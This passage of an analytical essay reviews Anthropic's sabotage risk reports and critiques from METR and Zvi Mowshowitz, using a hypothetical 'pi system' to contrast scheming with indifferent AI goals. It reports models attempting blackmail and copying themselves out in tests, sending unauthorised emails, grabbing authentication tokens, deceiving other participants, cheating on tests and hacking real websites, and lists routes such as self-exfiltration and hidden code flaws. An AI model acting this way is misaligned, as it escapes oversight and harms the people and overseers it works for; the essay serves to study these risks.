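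The categories are still useful despite Grace's objection. The disaster needed both causes, so removing either would have prevented it. Better training could have given the system different goals, and a law could have stopped Bob from buying it. The categories therefore work better as a list of causes to check than as a way to sort disasters into separate types.

### What Anthropic claims about its models' goals

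In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) assessed its own model Claude Opus 4 for what it calls sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It rated this risk "very low, but not completely negligible", partly because Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks and could not reliably hide what it was doing. The rating also relied on monitoring, security and the claim that the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable across interactions.

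That claim is narrower than saying the model had no bad goals. Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail people or steal a copy of itself in tests that put it in extreme situations and told it to consider the long-term consequences for its goals. Anthropic argues that these aims came largely from the test situation and were not signs of a deeper plan.

The assessment drew on more than a dozen kinds of behavioural test, hundreds of hours in which people probed the model, and records of ordinary use. In two earlier exercises, the same methods had exposed hidden misbehaviour in models that researchers had deliberately misaligned. But some of the evidence came from reading the model's written reasoning, and Anthropic acknowledges that training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information there. The assessment also made no significant use of tools that examine a model's internal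 workings.

The pilot report leaves out flattery and code written only to pass tests, because neither is sabotage. That is a reasonable limit for a report on catastrophes, but current models behave most like indifferent systems when they cheat on tests. Anthropic also considered whether such cheating had spread into wider deception and found no sign that it had.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 made a similar claim under the heading "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment". The same words appear in the contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from that month. METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 assessment and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It found several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis, and said it was confident partly because the public had already used the model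 for weeks without a major incident.

NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that Opus 4.6 sometimes sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks and aggressively acquired authentication tokens, which give access to accounts and services. Anthropic attributed the misalignment it saw to the model's attempts to complete its objective by any means, and thought better instructions could correct this. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that when testers told the model to pursue a narrow objective single-mindedly, it was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other participants.

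Anthropic treats this explanation as reassuring because it means the model has no secret aim. But the computing centre's system also completes its objective by any means. The explanation is reassuring if each objective is small and ends with the task, but much less so if the task lasts for months and the system controls a power supply.

By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

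| Assessment | Rating | Main claim about goals |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025, Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible | Dangerous goals that are stable across interactions are unlikely |
| February 2026, Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible | No dangerous coherent misaligned goals |
| August 2026, several models | Low | Severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have escaped notice |

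### Harm on purpose and harm in passing

The August report defines misalignment more carefully than the earlier ones. Its definition, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Risk Report*, applies to a particular computation that a model performs in a particular context. The computation is misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the model's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave.

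This definition covers only some of what the pi system does. A reasonable person would object to its plan to take the villagers' energy. But when it schedules work within its own 20 units, only the test of consistency with a constitution might reveal a problem.

The report's estimate of the danger is narrower. Mowshowitz summarises its scenario as an AI that does permanent damage on its own and on purpose. He objects that this leaves out a system that does harm while pursuing its own ends. His example is the attack on Hugging Face. The break-in could count as intentional, but he thinks most of the harm, including damage to OpenAI's own training process, was incidental.

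"On purpose" is ambiguous, since the pi system would intend to take the energy but not to leave anyone cold. Anthropic partly avoids this problem by listing eight specific routes to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself out of the company's control, hiding flaws in code or undermining government decisions. An indifferent system could find any of these useful, for the reasons Bostrom gave, so the list applies even to systems without ill will. It is less suited to by-products, such as the noise from the machines, that harm people without helping the system.

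Anthropic has a reason to exclude sloppy code and honest mistakes from its assessment, which would otherwise have to cover every careless programming error. But a system that doesn't know the villagers are trying to sleep is making a mistake, whereas one that knows and gives their sleep no weight is indifferent. A threat model could exclude such mistakes and still include indifference.

### Goals that wait for an opportunity

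The August report also distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which appears across a wide range of situations, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Anthropic is less confident that it can rule out serious harm from context-dependent misalignment. Mowshowitz doubts that this type is much less dangerous than the pervasive type, because the necessary condition might simply be that the system has a lot to gain.

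Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about that condition. Suppose the pi system passes 1,000 independent tests. A system that failed 0.3% of the time would do this only about once in 20 attempts (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the pi system's failure rate in similar situations is probably lower than 0.3%. But if the dam was out of reach in every test, the system could have passed them all even if it would seize the dam at the first chance. In terms of Carlsmith's four factors, we can't tell from the record whether the system has little ambition or just poor odds of success.

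Anthropic considers a similar possibility in a footnote to the 2025 report, which is that its models might have had dangerous goals but not believed they were yet in a situation where acting on them made sense. Anthropic thought this unlikely because it would have required implausibly strong awareness and complex reasoning.

That answer works well against a schemer that conceals its aims and waits, but less well against an indifferent system, which may have nothing to conceal. Such a system can pursue its goal openly for years and work out what to do when an opportunity arises.

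Such a system might still reveal its goals in small ways, such as taking extra computing time whenever it could. The tokens that Opus 4.6 collected could be a sign of this, or just of overeagerness on one task. Testers can also simulate larger opportunities, as Anthropic did in the blackmail tests, but models sometimes detect that a situation is artificial. Opus 4 showed clear signs of this in about 5% of conversations in one set of tests, though this didn't seem to change its behaviour much.

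Sometimes a system has options that nobody meant to give it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when the events at OpenAI prompted a review of past tests. The company had believed that its models could affect nothing outside the test, so its assessment of what they might do did not account for everything they could do.

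Even an accurate assessment may apply only to familiar failures. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model Claude Mythos Preview, then clarified three days later that some passages concerned risks from failures similar to those it had already found in that model, not all future alignment risks. A goal that nobody has seen before could easily fall outside that scope.
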